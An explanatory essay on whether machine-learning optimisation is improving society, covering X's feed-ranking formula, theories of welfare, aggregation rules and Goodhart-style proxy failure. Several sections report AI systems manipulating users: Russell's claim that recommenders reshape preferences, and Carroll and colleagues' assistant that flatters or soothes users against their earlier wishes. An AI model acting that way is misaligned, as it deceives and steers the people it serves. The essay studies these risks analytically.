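# Is AI optimisation improving or degrading society? Criteria and evidence for judging machine-learning systems at scale

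## The claim that machine learning is already optimising society

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which developers fit a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Companies and public bodies use such programs to order the posts in social media feeds, set prices, read medical scans and answer questions in chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Developers want each program to increase some quantity, such as time on the app, sales, correct diagnoses or thumbs-up ratings. Because these programs now make so many small decisions, some people claim, either as praise or as a complaint, that machine learning is already optimising society.

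The claim is unclear partly because "optimise" means making something as good as possible in everyday English, but in computer science it means choosing the option that scores highest on a stated quantity, the **objective**. Russell (2023), a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the textbook from which most students learn AI, explained this convention to a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*. On his account, a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives, and people supply those objectives. For example, programmers define checkmate for a chess program, and a driver gives a navigation app a destination. Whether an objective is worth pursuing is a separate question.

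### Three readings of the claim

On the single-goal reading, one system, or many systems acting as one, steers society towards one end. Supporting this reading would require evidence of a common objective, a mechanism that holds the systems to it, and a society that has moved towards it. The nearest thing to this claim comes from Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay that Fortune (2026) dates to June 2025, he wrote that the industry is "building a brain for the world". But he was describing something unfinished, built by many firms, that would adapt to each user rather than steer everybody towards one goal.

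On the more modest many-owners reading, each system optimises the objective its owner gave it, and society changes as a result, whether or not anyone intended the change. Supporting this claim requires evidence that owners set objectives and that their systems improve results on them. It also requires a comparison with what would have happened without the system or with a different one, because people may have changed for other reasons while the system was running.

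On the improvement reading, the claim is that these systems make people's lives better. Evidence for this must also include a standard of welfare and a count of both gains and losses, including losses to people who never signed up to use the systems.

The many-owners reading can be true while the improvement reading is false, because a rising metric shows only that the owner got more of what they measure. A feed might earn more by keeping people up until two in the morning. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi calls feeds "clearly aligned to the companies in question" and treats the user's longer-term interest as a further question. The owner's and user's interests can also coincide. A navigation app that shortens journeys serves both its owner and the driver, though perhaps not residents of the side streets it sends traffic down.

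### How a feed turns posts into an order

X, formerly Twitter, is a good running example because it has published much of the code for its "For You" feed, first in March 2023 and again in 2025 and 2026. The feed uses a **ranking algorithm**, which scores items for each user to determine which appear first.

When a user opens X, its servers gather candidate posts, about 1,700 in the 2025 version (Bekavac and Mayer, *A Code-Level Audit of X*, 2026). Some come from accounts the user follows. The system finds the rest among strangers' posts, using models of what the user has reacted to before. Filters then remove posts that are too old, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked.

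A model then estimates, for each remaining post, how likely the user is to react in each of several ways. X (2026) lists fifteen such reactions in the notes to its May 2026 code. They include liking, replying, reposting, clicking, watching a video, lingering on the post and following its author. Four of the fifteen signal dislike: marking the post "not interested", and muting, blocking or reporting its author. Recorded behaviour of this kind, including watch time and return visits, is called **engagement**. The model bases its estimates on the user's own history of engagement. X's engineers say that they have removed every hand-written rule about what makes a post relevant and now rely on the model instead.

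The system then boils the predictions down to one number. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

Score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

Likes, reposts and shares carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. The system adjusts the scores, for example by lowering them for authors who appear repeatedly, then sorts the posts by score and keeps the top ones. A final check removes spam and violent material, and the servers insert the advertisements.

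### Where people choose the objective

The data do not determine how much weight a platform should give each reaction. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) treats estimating how a user will react as a forecasting task, and deciding how much each reaction is worth as a judgement by the platform. In X's 2023 code, a reply counted 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. In the new weights X published in August 2026, a reply counted 5.0.

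The toy calculation below shows how much depends on this. It uses invented probabilities and keeps the weights for likes and reposts at their 2023 values.

| | Like | Repost | Reply | Score with reply at 13.5 | Score with reply at 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 20% | 5% | 1% | 0.285 | 0.200 |
| Post B | 4% | 1% | 2% | 0.300 | 0.130 |

The feed ranks Post B first with the old reply weight and Post A first, by a wide margin, with the new one. The ranking changed only because the company changed how much it values a reply. The model's forecasts and the users are the same in both columns.

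The company also chose to add the reactions up, so enough likes can make up for having no replies. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 algorithm and simulated it on posts from the 2024 US election. Changing the weights did little to reduce the extra exposure that posts linking to low-credibility sources received, and sometimes increased it. Holding a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotations reduced this extra exposure substantially, with no loss of engagement. A simulation cannot establish what real users would have done, but this one does show that "the algorithm" consists of several decisions that a company could make differently.

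People also choose what to optimise when they test changes to the ranking. Engineers give a new version to a random group of users, leave another group on the old one, and compare numbers that somebody has chosen. According to the newsletter jasmi.news, product companies routinely release a change to everybody if the right numbers go up without obvious side effects. This testing can matter as much as the formula, since a company that keeps whichever version brings people back most often is selecting for return visits, even if they appear nowhere in its code.

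Outsiders can see only part of this. Bekavac and Mayer traced X's feed backwards through the 2025 code and found thirteen points where the system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X did not release. They found that the filtering and ranking components were among the hardest to inspect. The German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, raises a similar doubt about the later release, which leaves out the training data and the final model. No one outside X can confirm that X runs the published code. The public evidence therefore establishes that X pursues engagement and roughly how, but not the exact method.

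Engagement is also a **proxy**, a measurable quantity used in place of the outcome people care about. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2024) write that a recommender "predicts clicks but hopes to identify preferences", and people can click mindlessly. A study reported in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) found that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest. A proxy can still be useful, but how useful depends on how closely it tracks the outcome once a system starts optimising for it.

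### What Altman and Russell claim about feeds

Altman's essay contains the best-known version of the complaint, that "social media feeds are an example of misaligned AI". A misaligned system works towards something other than what people want from it. Altman argues that feeds are very good at inferring short-term preferences and keep people scrolling by "exploiting something in your brain that overrides your long-term preference". He had tweeted much the same thing earlier. Before either remark, Quanta Magazine (2020) had named YouTube's recommender, which aimed to maximise viewing time, as the most alarming case of misaligned AI.

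Russell goes further. He told the Senate that recommender systems, which companies train to maximise clicks or engagement, learn to manipulate users by making them more predictable over time. He explained the mechanism in an interview with Pomeroy, in *The promises and perils of AI*. The system represents a person only as a click history, and it learns a policy, a rule for choosing the next item from that history, to maximise clicks over the long run. If some sequence of items turns a person "into somebody else" who clicks more readily, the policy will favour that sequence. Russell adds that people with extreme tastes are probably easier to predict, so he expects polarisation as a by-product.

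These are different claims, although people often quote them together. Altman's claim could be true of a user whose tastes never change. She wants to read a novel but also wants to see the next post, and the feed caters to the weaker wish. Researchers can test that by comparing what people click with what they say they want on reflection. Russell claims that the feed changes the wishes themselves. To test that, researchers would have to follow similar people whose feeds are ranked differently for a long time.

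Russell's mechanism works only if the system optimises over a long run of future clicks and the effect of content on taste is large enough for the system to detect amid the noise. That effect must also be worth more than the easy gain from showing people what they already like. X's published formula does not obviously meet the first condition, because all fifteen of its predictions concern the user's reaction to the post in question, not what the user will be like next month. The testing loop could introduce longer-run aims indirectly, but only slowly and crudely.

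For evidence, Russell relies on theory and simulation, chiefly a Berkeley study he co-authored. According to CITRIS, the University of California research institute that hosted the work, the team found that certain recommender systems try to manipulate users' preferences and mood, and proposed a way for companies to pick systems that do so less. Russell told Pomeroy that the available data are suggestive but "not conclusive", and he told the Senate that company secrecy made large-scale tests impossible.

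That last point was too strong even in 2023. Li and Gao list experiments on real Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election. In one, showing people less content from like-minded sources did not measurably change their attitudes, which supports sceptics who think the power of algorithms is exaggerated. But Li and Gao also cite a field experiment in which news exposure through Facebook's algorithm did affect hostility between parties.

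### The case that AI is already helping

The optimistic statement comes from the same essay by Altman. He writes that recent systems "significantly amplify the output of people using them" and that scientists already report being two or three times more productive. Even the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please! calls him "hardly a disinterested observer" in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*. He describes the higher output in the present tense but says the gains to quality of life "will be enormous", so he does not claim that AI has already raised living standards.

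The productivity figure is hearsay, since Altman names neither the scientists nor the measure. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Zvi quotes, asked why the scientists' wages hadn't doubled or tripled too. Zvi put the question to one of OpenAI's own models and got a reasonable list of answers, including that pay follows bargaining more closely than raw output and can lag a technical change by years. Flat wages therefore would not refute Altman's claim. A direct measure of what the scientists produce would help to test it, but would not show who benefits.

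Ordinary users have offered a milder endorsement. Ipsos polled almost 20,000 people in 28 countries for the World Economic Forum. Pomeroy reports that a majority said products using AI already made their lives easier in areas such as education, shopping and transport, but only half trusted companies that use AI as much as they trusted other companies. The poll is several years old, and making life easier is a modest benefit, but the respondents were at least speaking from their own experience.

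### Reach, and how researchers measure an effect

Good public figures on reach are scarce. Russell says recommenders determine what billions of people read and watch every day. EU law classes X among the services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. A worldwide figure of 550 million appears in the title of CodePointer's *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, but this is a programming newsletter and weak evidence for the number. Altman wrote in 2025 that hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT every day, which is a company's account of its own product.

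A feed with half a billion users has little influence if those users would have read the same things without it. The best way to measure its influence is a **randomised experiment**. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups, change one thing for one group, such as the order of the feed, and compare the groups afterwards. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the change. Companies test new rankings the same way. But comparing two groups of users doesn't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once, because newspapers and politicians would then adapt too.

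Experiments use different scales, so researchers often report effects in **standard deviations** (SD), a measure of how far people's scores typically fall from the average. If people rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10 and the SD is 2 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is 0.2 points, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. Few people would notice that change in themselves, but it can still matter across a population. If scores follow a bell curve and everyone's drops by 0.1 SD, the share of people more than 2 SD below the old average rises from about 2.3% to 2.9%. Among 100 million users, that is roughly 600,000 more people.

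## What would count as society being better or worse off

Philosophers use **welfare**, or well-being, to mean how well a life is going for the person living it. Anyone who claims that AI has made society better or worse relies on an account of welfare and a rule for weighing one person's gain against another's loss. People rarely state either, and reasonable people can choose differently and reach opposite conclusions from the same facts.

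A woman might open her feed at nine in the evening and enjoy scrolling until midnight. The next morning, short of sleep, she wishes she had stopped after half an hour. Did the feed make her better off?

### Three accounts of one evening

Philosophers usually divide theories of welfare into hedonist, desire and objective list theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. The division comes from a 1984 book by Derek Parfit, and some philosophers argue for a wider one, for example in *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*.

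For a hedonist, welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. The three enjoyable hours count in the feed's favour. The regret and the tiredness count against it only to the extent that they feel bad. If both pass by breakfast, the evening was probably good for her, unless she would have enjoyed something else more. A researcher who accepts this account should measure feelings, for example by asking people about their mood several times during the evening and the next day.

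The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, without your knowing that you were plugged in. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because we want to do things and not just feel as if we were doing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism on this ground alone. A hedonist can reply that people get more pleasure when they care about real achievements than when they chase pleasure directly, so the reluctance to plug in is a useful habit.

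On a desire account, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Economists came to favour this account partly because anybody can observe choices, whereas pleasure is private and hard to compare between people. A person's **revealed preference** is what she seems to want, judging by what she does. The woman kept scrolling when she could have stopped, so by this measure the feed gave her what she wanted. But her **stated preference**, what she says she wants when asked, was for half an hour. Somebody therefore has to decide which preference counts before the desire account can be used to judge whether the evening went well for her.

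Parfit showed why being better off can't simply mean having as many desires satisfied as possible. His example is a free drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving every morning, which another dose always satisfies. Taking it would add thousands of satisfied desires to your life, but hardly anyone thinks it would make your life better. One fix is to prioritise desires about how one's life should go as a whole, which would favour the woman's morning judgement. But people can form these desires in ignorance. The Stanford entry describes an orphan raised in a monastery who chooses to remain a monk because he knows of no other kind of life. Someone who has never spent an evening without a phone is in a slightly similar position.

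On an objective list account, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Typical lists include knowledge and friendship, and many philosophers add autonomy (running one's own life). Whether the woman is better off then depends on what she did during those three hours. Chatting with old friends or learning how to fix the boiler would count as a benefit, to be weighed against the sleep she lost. The researcher would have to record sleep, knowledge and social contact directly.

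Critics call such lists elitist because they seem to let philosophers tell people what is good for them. One answer is to count an item only when the person also enjoys or wants it. Another is that someone can believe a life would go better with less scrolling without having to support a ban on the feed.

Surveys of **subjective well-being**, people's own reports of their mood or satisfaction with life, cut across this division. Mood reports fit a hedonist's view of well-being. When people rate their life as a whole, they come closer to judging whether they are getting what they want, so someone can feel cheerful all evening and still give her life a lower rating.

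### When the system changes what people want

Researchers can at least use the woman's regret to judge the feed. If she no longer feels any regret after another year of scrolling, the feed may have become better for her, or it may have changed the standard she judges it by.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem formally. In its opening example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to order fast food. If the company has trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, the assistant may have learned that easing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does. Alice then ends up content with a diet she would have rejected at the start.

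Computer scientists usually represent what a person wants with one fixed reward function, R, which scores each step the system takes. The system looks for the behaviour with the highest expected total. Carroll and colleagues let the function vary with the person's state of mind, θ, and let the system's actions change θ as well as the outside world:

Total = Σ R_θ (situation, action, next situation)

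The same step can now get different scores depending on the person's state of mind, so somebody must choose which state of mind to use. In the paper's example, a recommender could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob scores the first piece of conspiracy material at −100, but once converted he scores each further piece at +100. A system that adds up Bob's scores at each moment reaches a total of +100 by the third piece, and from then on it does better by converting him than by leaving him alone. Recommenders trained to maximise long-term engagement have roughly this objective.

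We can't tell from the arithmetic whether the conversion was wrong. If Bob were a reluctant pupil and the material were mathematics, the same numbers would fit good teaching. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare different standards for judging the system, and each has a serious drawback.

*Earlier preferences.* A system that optimises for Bob's original preferences won't try to change them. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, its best strategy is to keep him one, and even to draw him back if he starts to doubt. Satisfying someone's earlier preferences can also make them miserable later. Carroll and colleagues borrow Parfit's example of Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it.

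One possible standard is what people prefer later, since they often judge better in hindsight. But a system scored on those later judgments gains by influencing them, through flattery or concealment if those work. If it changes what someone values, that person may then approve of the change.

*Informed preferences.* The system could instead serve what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned well. This standard handles the monk's case better than the other two. But Bob thinks he became better informed, so someone has to decide what counts as being informed, and that judgement is as much moral as factual.

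A more cautious rule lets the system act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to the system doing nothing. No version of Bob could object, but in his case the rule permits only inaction. Another rule uses the preferences people would have developed without the system, which gives up the main benefit of a tutor or a therapy app. Carroll and colleagues examined eight rules and found that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful.

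A system that optimises only for short-term results, such as X's published formula, gains little from spending weeks converting anyone, but it can still promote clickbait. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately and erodes readers' trust later, which such a system doesn't take into account. Carroll and colleagues say that YouTube explored longer time horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

These results are theoretical. The examples are tiny and assume that the designer knows everyone's preferences perfectly. They show that each rule can fail, but not how often real feeds change people's preferences. Two years later, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) still describes the goal of alignment as underdetermined until someone specifies which of a person's changing preferences count. A survey finding that current users are satisfied therefore can't settle whether a feed is good for them. It helps to know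 what they wanted before they started using it, and what similar people who don't use it want now.

### Adding up gains and losses

Even if we could measure each person's welfare perfectly, we would still have to decide how to combine the results. Suppose 100 people all start at a welfare of 10, and a new system raises 90 of them to 11 and lowers the other 10 people to 5.

| Rule | Before | After | Verdict | Ethical view |
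|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up everyone's welfare | 1,000 | 1,040 | Better | Utilitarianism |
| Add up −1/x, where x is a person's welfare | −10 | about −10.18 | Worse | Prioritarianism |
| Look at the worst-off person | 10 | 5 | Worse | Maximin |

Suppose a system raises the welfare of 90 people from 10 to 11 and lowers that of ten others from 10 to 5. Utilitarians count a unit of welfare equally whoever gets it, so they would judge society better off, because the gains total 90 and the losses 50. Prioritarians think a unit matters more the worse off its recipient is. One way to express this is to value a welfare level of x at −1/x. Each gain then adds about 0.009, while each loss subtracts 0.1, eleven times as much. Offsetting the ten losses would take 110 winners, so by this measure society is worse off.

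Prioritarians can also disagree among themselves. Those who add up the logarithm of each person's welfare, which gives a milder priority to the badly off, would approve of the system, since 73 winners would be enough. Maximin, often associated with the philosopher John Rawls, is the extreme case, in which no number of winners can make up for the worst-off losing half their welfare. An egalitarian would also object that everyone was equal before and now they are not.

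A well-known argument supports plain addition. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) recounts the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 proof that society's preferences must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if two conditions hold. Society must follow the standard axioms for rational choice under risk, and it must be indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. Anyone who wants to keep −1/x has to reject one of these conditions or deny that utility in Harsanyi's sense is the same as welfare. The theorem also doesn't specify the weights, so it doesn't by itself establish that everybody counts equally.

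Designers can combine the rules. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to choose an AI system that produces the highest total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. In the 100-person example, a rule that nobody may lose more than 2 points would block the system despite the higher total. The researchers assume that a weighted list of features can represent what each person wants, which simplifies the mathematics but may be wrong. They also cite work showing that the standard way of training chat assistants on human ratings, which pools everyone's answers, can give minority groups too little weight.

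In this example, average welfare rises from 10 to 10.4. An experiment that reported only the average would show a modest improvement but not reveal that ten people's welfare had halved.

It also assumes that we know which 100 people to count. An effect on people who did not choose to use a system, like the navigation app's extra traffic on side streets, is an **externality**. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, argue that designers should identify everyone affected before they settle on an objective, because people the objective leaves out are easy to miss. They imagine an office that gives staff time slots at the water cooler. Queues get shorter, but colleagues lose some of the chance conversations they relied on, which nobody had included in the objective.

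### Rights, consent and fair procedure

Welfarists think welfare is the only thing that ultimately matters. Others hold that a system can wrong someone even if it makes people better off overall. Suppose the ten losers had lost a fair lottery for places in a housing scheme, and compare that with the system falsely accusing them of fraud. The welfare scores could be identical, yet most of us would judge the two cases very differently. The false accusation violates a right, which is something people are owed even when ignoring it would raise total welfare. Welfarists reply that rights are themselves ways of protecting welfare. That may be so, but welfare scores alone still wouldn't distinguish the lottery from the false accusation.

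The second case resembles what happened in the Netherlands. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Zurich, describes a Dutch system for detecting childcare benefit fraud that disproportionately flagged low-income families and minorities. The resulting false accusations ruined some of them financially. In Australia, the automated "robodebt" scheme miscalculated how much welfare claimants had been overpaid and then pursued them for the money.

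Such cases make the ability to contest a decision important in its own right. To contest one, a claimant has to know that a program was involved, find out why it reached its result and get hold of an official who can reverse it. Baumann notes that people can question a human decision-maker or hold one accountable, but many people affected by these systems don't know that machine learning was involved. A faulty program can also repeat a mistake across a whole country before anyone notices.

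Fair treatment of groups is another criterion, and it can conflict with welfare. Computer scientists have many formulas for fairness, such as equal error rates across groups, and Baumann argues that each one involves a moral choice. He also found cases where a constraint meant to make a system fairer left some subgroups significantly worse off. Someone who cares about welfare would drop the constraint in those cases, but someone who thinks people are owed equal treatment might keep it.

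Consent is harder to define. A runner might be glad for a coach to change what she enjoys, but resent a feed for doing the same thing unannounced. Carroll and colleagues concede that their model can't directly express a person's wishes about which influences to accept. People affected by a system they don't use, like residents of the busy side street, have had no chance to consent.

### How published frameworks choose indicators

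Institutions that have to measure welfare mostly measure a bit of everything rather than choose between the philosophical accounts. The fullest attempt for AI is IEEE 7010, a standard published in 2020 by the engineering association IEEE. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who served on its working group, describe the process in their paper *IEEE 7010*. An organisation first considers how its system might affect users and other people, and asks them too. It then picks indicators from twelve areas of life and puts them on a dashboard, with the source of each and the reason for choosing it. It collects data from users before and after they use the system, and from similar people who don't use it. Finally, it uses the results to change the product, and repeats the process.

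The twelve areas are affect (mood), satisfaction with life, psychological well-being, health, education, work, economy, community, culture, government, environment and human settlements. Most of them would fit an objective list, while affect is what a hedonist would measure. Human rights indicators come under government, so a violated right is counted as one indicator among many. For the woman with the phone, affect might go up while health goes down, and the company would have to decide for itself how to weigh the two.

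*Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) notes that IEEE 7010 covers more aspects of life than most tools of its time, which concentrated on bias and transparency. For example, it might lead a developer to track air pollution. But the standard is voluntary, and Schiff and colleagues could not point to any case studies when it appeared.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, takes a similar approach to whole nations in its well-being framework. According to Schiff and colleagues, the framework combines people's own reports with outside measures such as health and income. The areas they list are the same as IEEE's, except for affect and satisfaction with life.

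Other researchers have started from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, 17 goals with 169 targets that governments agreed to pursue by 2030. In *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals*, Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues (2020) had experts look for published evidence on each target and agree on whether AI could help or hinder it. They concluded that AI could help with 134 targets (79%) and hinder 59 (35%). These add up to 193, so at least 24 targets are in both groups. When the team gave less weight to evidence that fitted a target poorly, the shares fell to 71% and 23%.

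These numbers don't show that AI does more than twice as much good as harm, though people sometimes quote them that way. Each target counts once, whatever the size of the effect, and "could help" covers things that nobody has done yet. Vinuesa and colleagues say that much of the favourable evidence comes from laboratories, small datasets and prototypes, and that AI researchers' preference for quantitative methods may bias the count towards benefits. The study's definition of AI is also very broad, and its discussion of harms even includes Bitcoin's electricity use.

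Later work has partly addressed the gap between potential and use. *The potential of artificial intelligence for achieving healthy and sustainable societies* (2022) extends the analysis for health, cities and climate. *Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people*, a systematic review, covers applications already in use. Vinuesa and colleagues had judged that AI could help with every target on poverty, clean water and clean energy, but the review found no adopted uses directly linked to any of those three goals. Of the uses it identified, 44.4% concerned industry, innovation and infrastructure, and 27.2% concerned health. The review counts uses rather than effects, so it doesn't establish that the health applications made anybody healthier.

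The Sustainable Development Goals are an incomplete measure of whether society is better off. The UN Statistics Division's *SDG monitoring in the AI era* assesses progress on the 139 targets that have trend data, leaving 30 unassessed. Wars, harvests and government budgets affect these trends as well as AI, so the trends can't show how much of the change AI caused.

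## Why optimising a proxy can lower welfare

Welfare is hard to measure, so companies and governments usually try to raise something easier to measure. Schools try to raise test scores, and governments try to raise GDP. Goodhart's law is a warning about this habit. It comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 work on monetary policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, quotes his remark that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits that wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

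The law is too strong if taken literally. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more careful claim that even if a proxy and a goal tend to rise together in ordinary cases, whatever maximises the proxy need not maximise the goal. This doesn't imply that every proxy becomes harmful. The outcome depends on the measure, the options open to the system and the setting.

### Four ways a proxy fails

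David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises:

- *Regressional:* the proxy matches the goal imperfectly, so picking the top scorers also picks the lucky ones. A university that admits the students with the best exam marks gets some who merely had a good day.
- *Extremal:* the proxy tracks the goal in the usual range but not far outside it. Staff who work longer hours may get more done, but not at 100 hours a week.
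- *Causal:* the proxy and the goal go together, but raising one doesn't raise the other. Children in homes full of books tend to read well, yet posting a crate of books to every home may change little.
- *Adversarial:* people who benefit from a high score game the measure. A city pays a bounty for rats' tails, and residents start breeding rats.

Regressional failure is usually the mildest. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a coach who picks basketball players on height alone. The coach won't get the best team but will probably do better than by choosing at random, and can allow for the error by treating height as only one piece of evidence. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate, because the proxy can work well throughout testing and then break down when the system searches beyond the range of options tested.

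A feed that rewards replies could go wrong in four ways at once. The model overrates some posts. A few replies may indicate an interesting post, while 500 may indicate an argument. A button that makes replying easier would produce more replies without improving any post, and authors soon learn to end with a provocative question. Spotify's *When Proxy Metrics Break*, which the company publishes alongside its product-testing software, describes the same problem with "likes" for songs. A like is informative when a listener offers it unprompted, but once a team designs features to get more likes, each one becomes a weaker sign that people are discovering music they love.

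### When choosing more carefully makes things worse

Over-optimising a proxy can be useless or harmful. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law. They prove that which one occurs depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is extremely large.

Suppose a feed ranks a million posts whose true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10. Its scores are correct for nearly all of them, but 100 posts of ordinary quality score 50 points too high. If the feed shows people the top 1,000 posts, 900 are excellent and 100 are ordinary, for an average quality of about 9.5. If it shows only the top 100, all of them are the overrated posts, and average quality drops to 5, no better than choosing at random. If every error had been smaller than a point, the top 100 would still have been excellent.

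*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also covers a benign case, in which harder optimisation stays useful because the goal itself varies more wildly than the errors. When a few songs are vastly better than the rest, even a fairly inaccurate measure will tend to find them. To decide whether to trust a proxy, a company therefore has to check the items the system puts at the top, because average accuracy doesn't show how good those items are.

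### A proxy that leaves things out

Some proxies fail because of what they omit, even though they measure everything they include correctly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this case mathematically.

In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, and a person's welfare, U, rises whenever any of them rises. The designer gives the system a proxy that includes only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. Every attribute uses some of a limited shared resource, such as money or attention, and has a floor below which it can't fall. The system may take any route through the possible states, as long as it eventually pushes the proxy as high as it will go.

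By Theorem 1, if the system settles at a final state, every unnamed attribute is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resource to increase a named attribute and raise the proxy further, so it would not have settled. This result does not depend on malice or on any error about the attributes the proxy does name.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a content feed with four attributes: ad revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers use A + B as their proxy. The formulas are:

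Welfare = A + B + C + D

Limit: A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

The limit stands for users' finite attention and screen space. The table adds a starting point and a floor of 0 for each attribute. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real platform.

| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy (A + B) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
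| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy, A + B, rises at every step, while welfare rises and then falls, so a company that tracked only the proxy would miss the decline. At the start, the feed has plenty of diversity and well-being and hardly any revenue, so an extra unit of A lowers C by only about a seventh of a unit. By the third row, an extra unit of A lowers C by seven units. The last step adds about 0.14 to the proxy and removes the remaining 2 units of diversity and well-being.

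The welfare total here belongs to what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a "principal", who can be a user, a designer or a company, and it includes ad revenue. Without ad revenue, the other three attributes sum to 15 at the start, 15 again at (5, 5, 5, 5) and 7.1 at the end. The four-unit improvement in the middle of the table is entirely the company's revenue, because the gain in engagement quality exactly offsets what users lose in diversity and well-being.

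### How far the omitted things can fall

By Theorem 1, the attributes the proxy omits end up at their lowest levels, which might still be tolerable. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the loss of welfare has no limit. For any level of welfare, fully optimising the proxy brings welfare to that level or lower if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every fixed proxy that omits at least one attribute and rises with each attribute it includes.

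The theorem also requires a compactness condition on welfare and resources together. Roughly, if you push the world far enough in any direction, you must either run out of resources or reduce welfare below whatever level you picked. Diminishing returns produce this under some further technical assumptions. Each extra unit of revenue then adds less welfare for the resources it uses than the one before, so at some point pursuing more revenue stops being worthwhile.

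The result depends heavily on the floor, which is the lowest level a good can fall to. *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper by Neth, gives a simpler example with two goods, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Welfare is x + y, the limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is happiness alone. With a floor of 0, the system ends at about (4.25, 0). Welfare therefore falls from 6 to 4.25 for someone who started at (3, 3), but rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, for someone who started at (2, 2).

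Now lower the floor for beauty to −10. Happiness rises only from 4.25 to 4.32, and welfare falls to about −5.7. The system gives up ten units of beauty for less than a tenth of a unit of happiness, because beauty doesn't appear in its objective. (The content feed can't show a loss like this. Its limit squares the scores, so a negative score uses up resources just as a positive one does, and welfare stops falling at 14.1.)

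Neth objects that Theorem 2 shows what would happen if floors were low, and they might not be. For a feed, the floor depends partly on whether unhappy users can leave. If a benefits agency falsely accuses a family of fraud, the family can't opt out, and its welfare can fall much further than a feed user's.

He also objects that compactness rules out any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although a proxy can do harm on such views too. His simpler condition is that some unnamed attribute is above its floor today, and every possible world in which it hits the floor is worse than today's. If so, optimising the proxy to the end must leave us worse off than doing nothing. One of his examples is a university department that maximises its number of publications. It might reasonably accept slightly less significant papers in return for more of them, but no number of papers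 would make up for all of them being insignificant.

### What the model takes for granted

The model assumes that improving one attribute must worsen another. Real systems often have room to improve several at once; removing spam from a feed, for example, can improve all four attributes. The model also leaves out attributes that support one another. If miserable users close their accounts, the company has a financial reason to protect their well-being even though it isn't in the objective.

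Unlimited optimisation is a stronger assumption. Both theorems concern only the end of the process, not how fast a system gets there. In the content example, welfare peaks when the proxy has made about two-thirds of its possible gain, and falls below its starting level only after the proxy has made about 99% of that gain. The percentages depend on the numbers chosen, but in this example a company that stopped early would have raised welfare. Determining whether a real feed has passed its peak requires some measure of what the proxy omits.

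Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell relax the assumption of a fixed proxy. One of their remedies is to forbid the system from changing unnamed attributes. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but no gain is possible in the content example because holding C and D at 7 uses 98 of the 100 available units.

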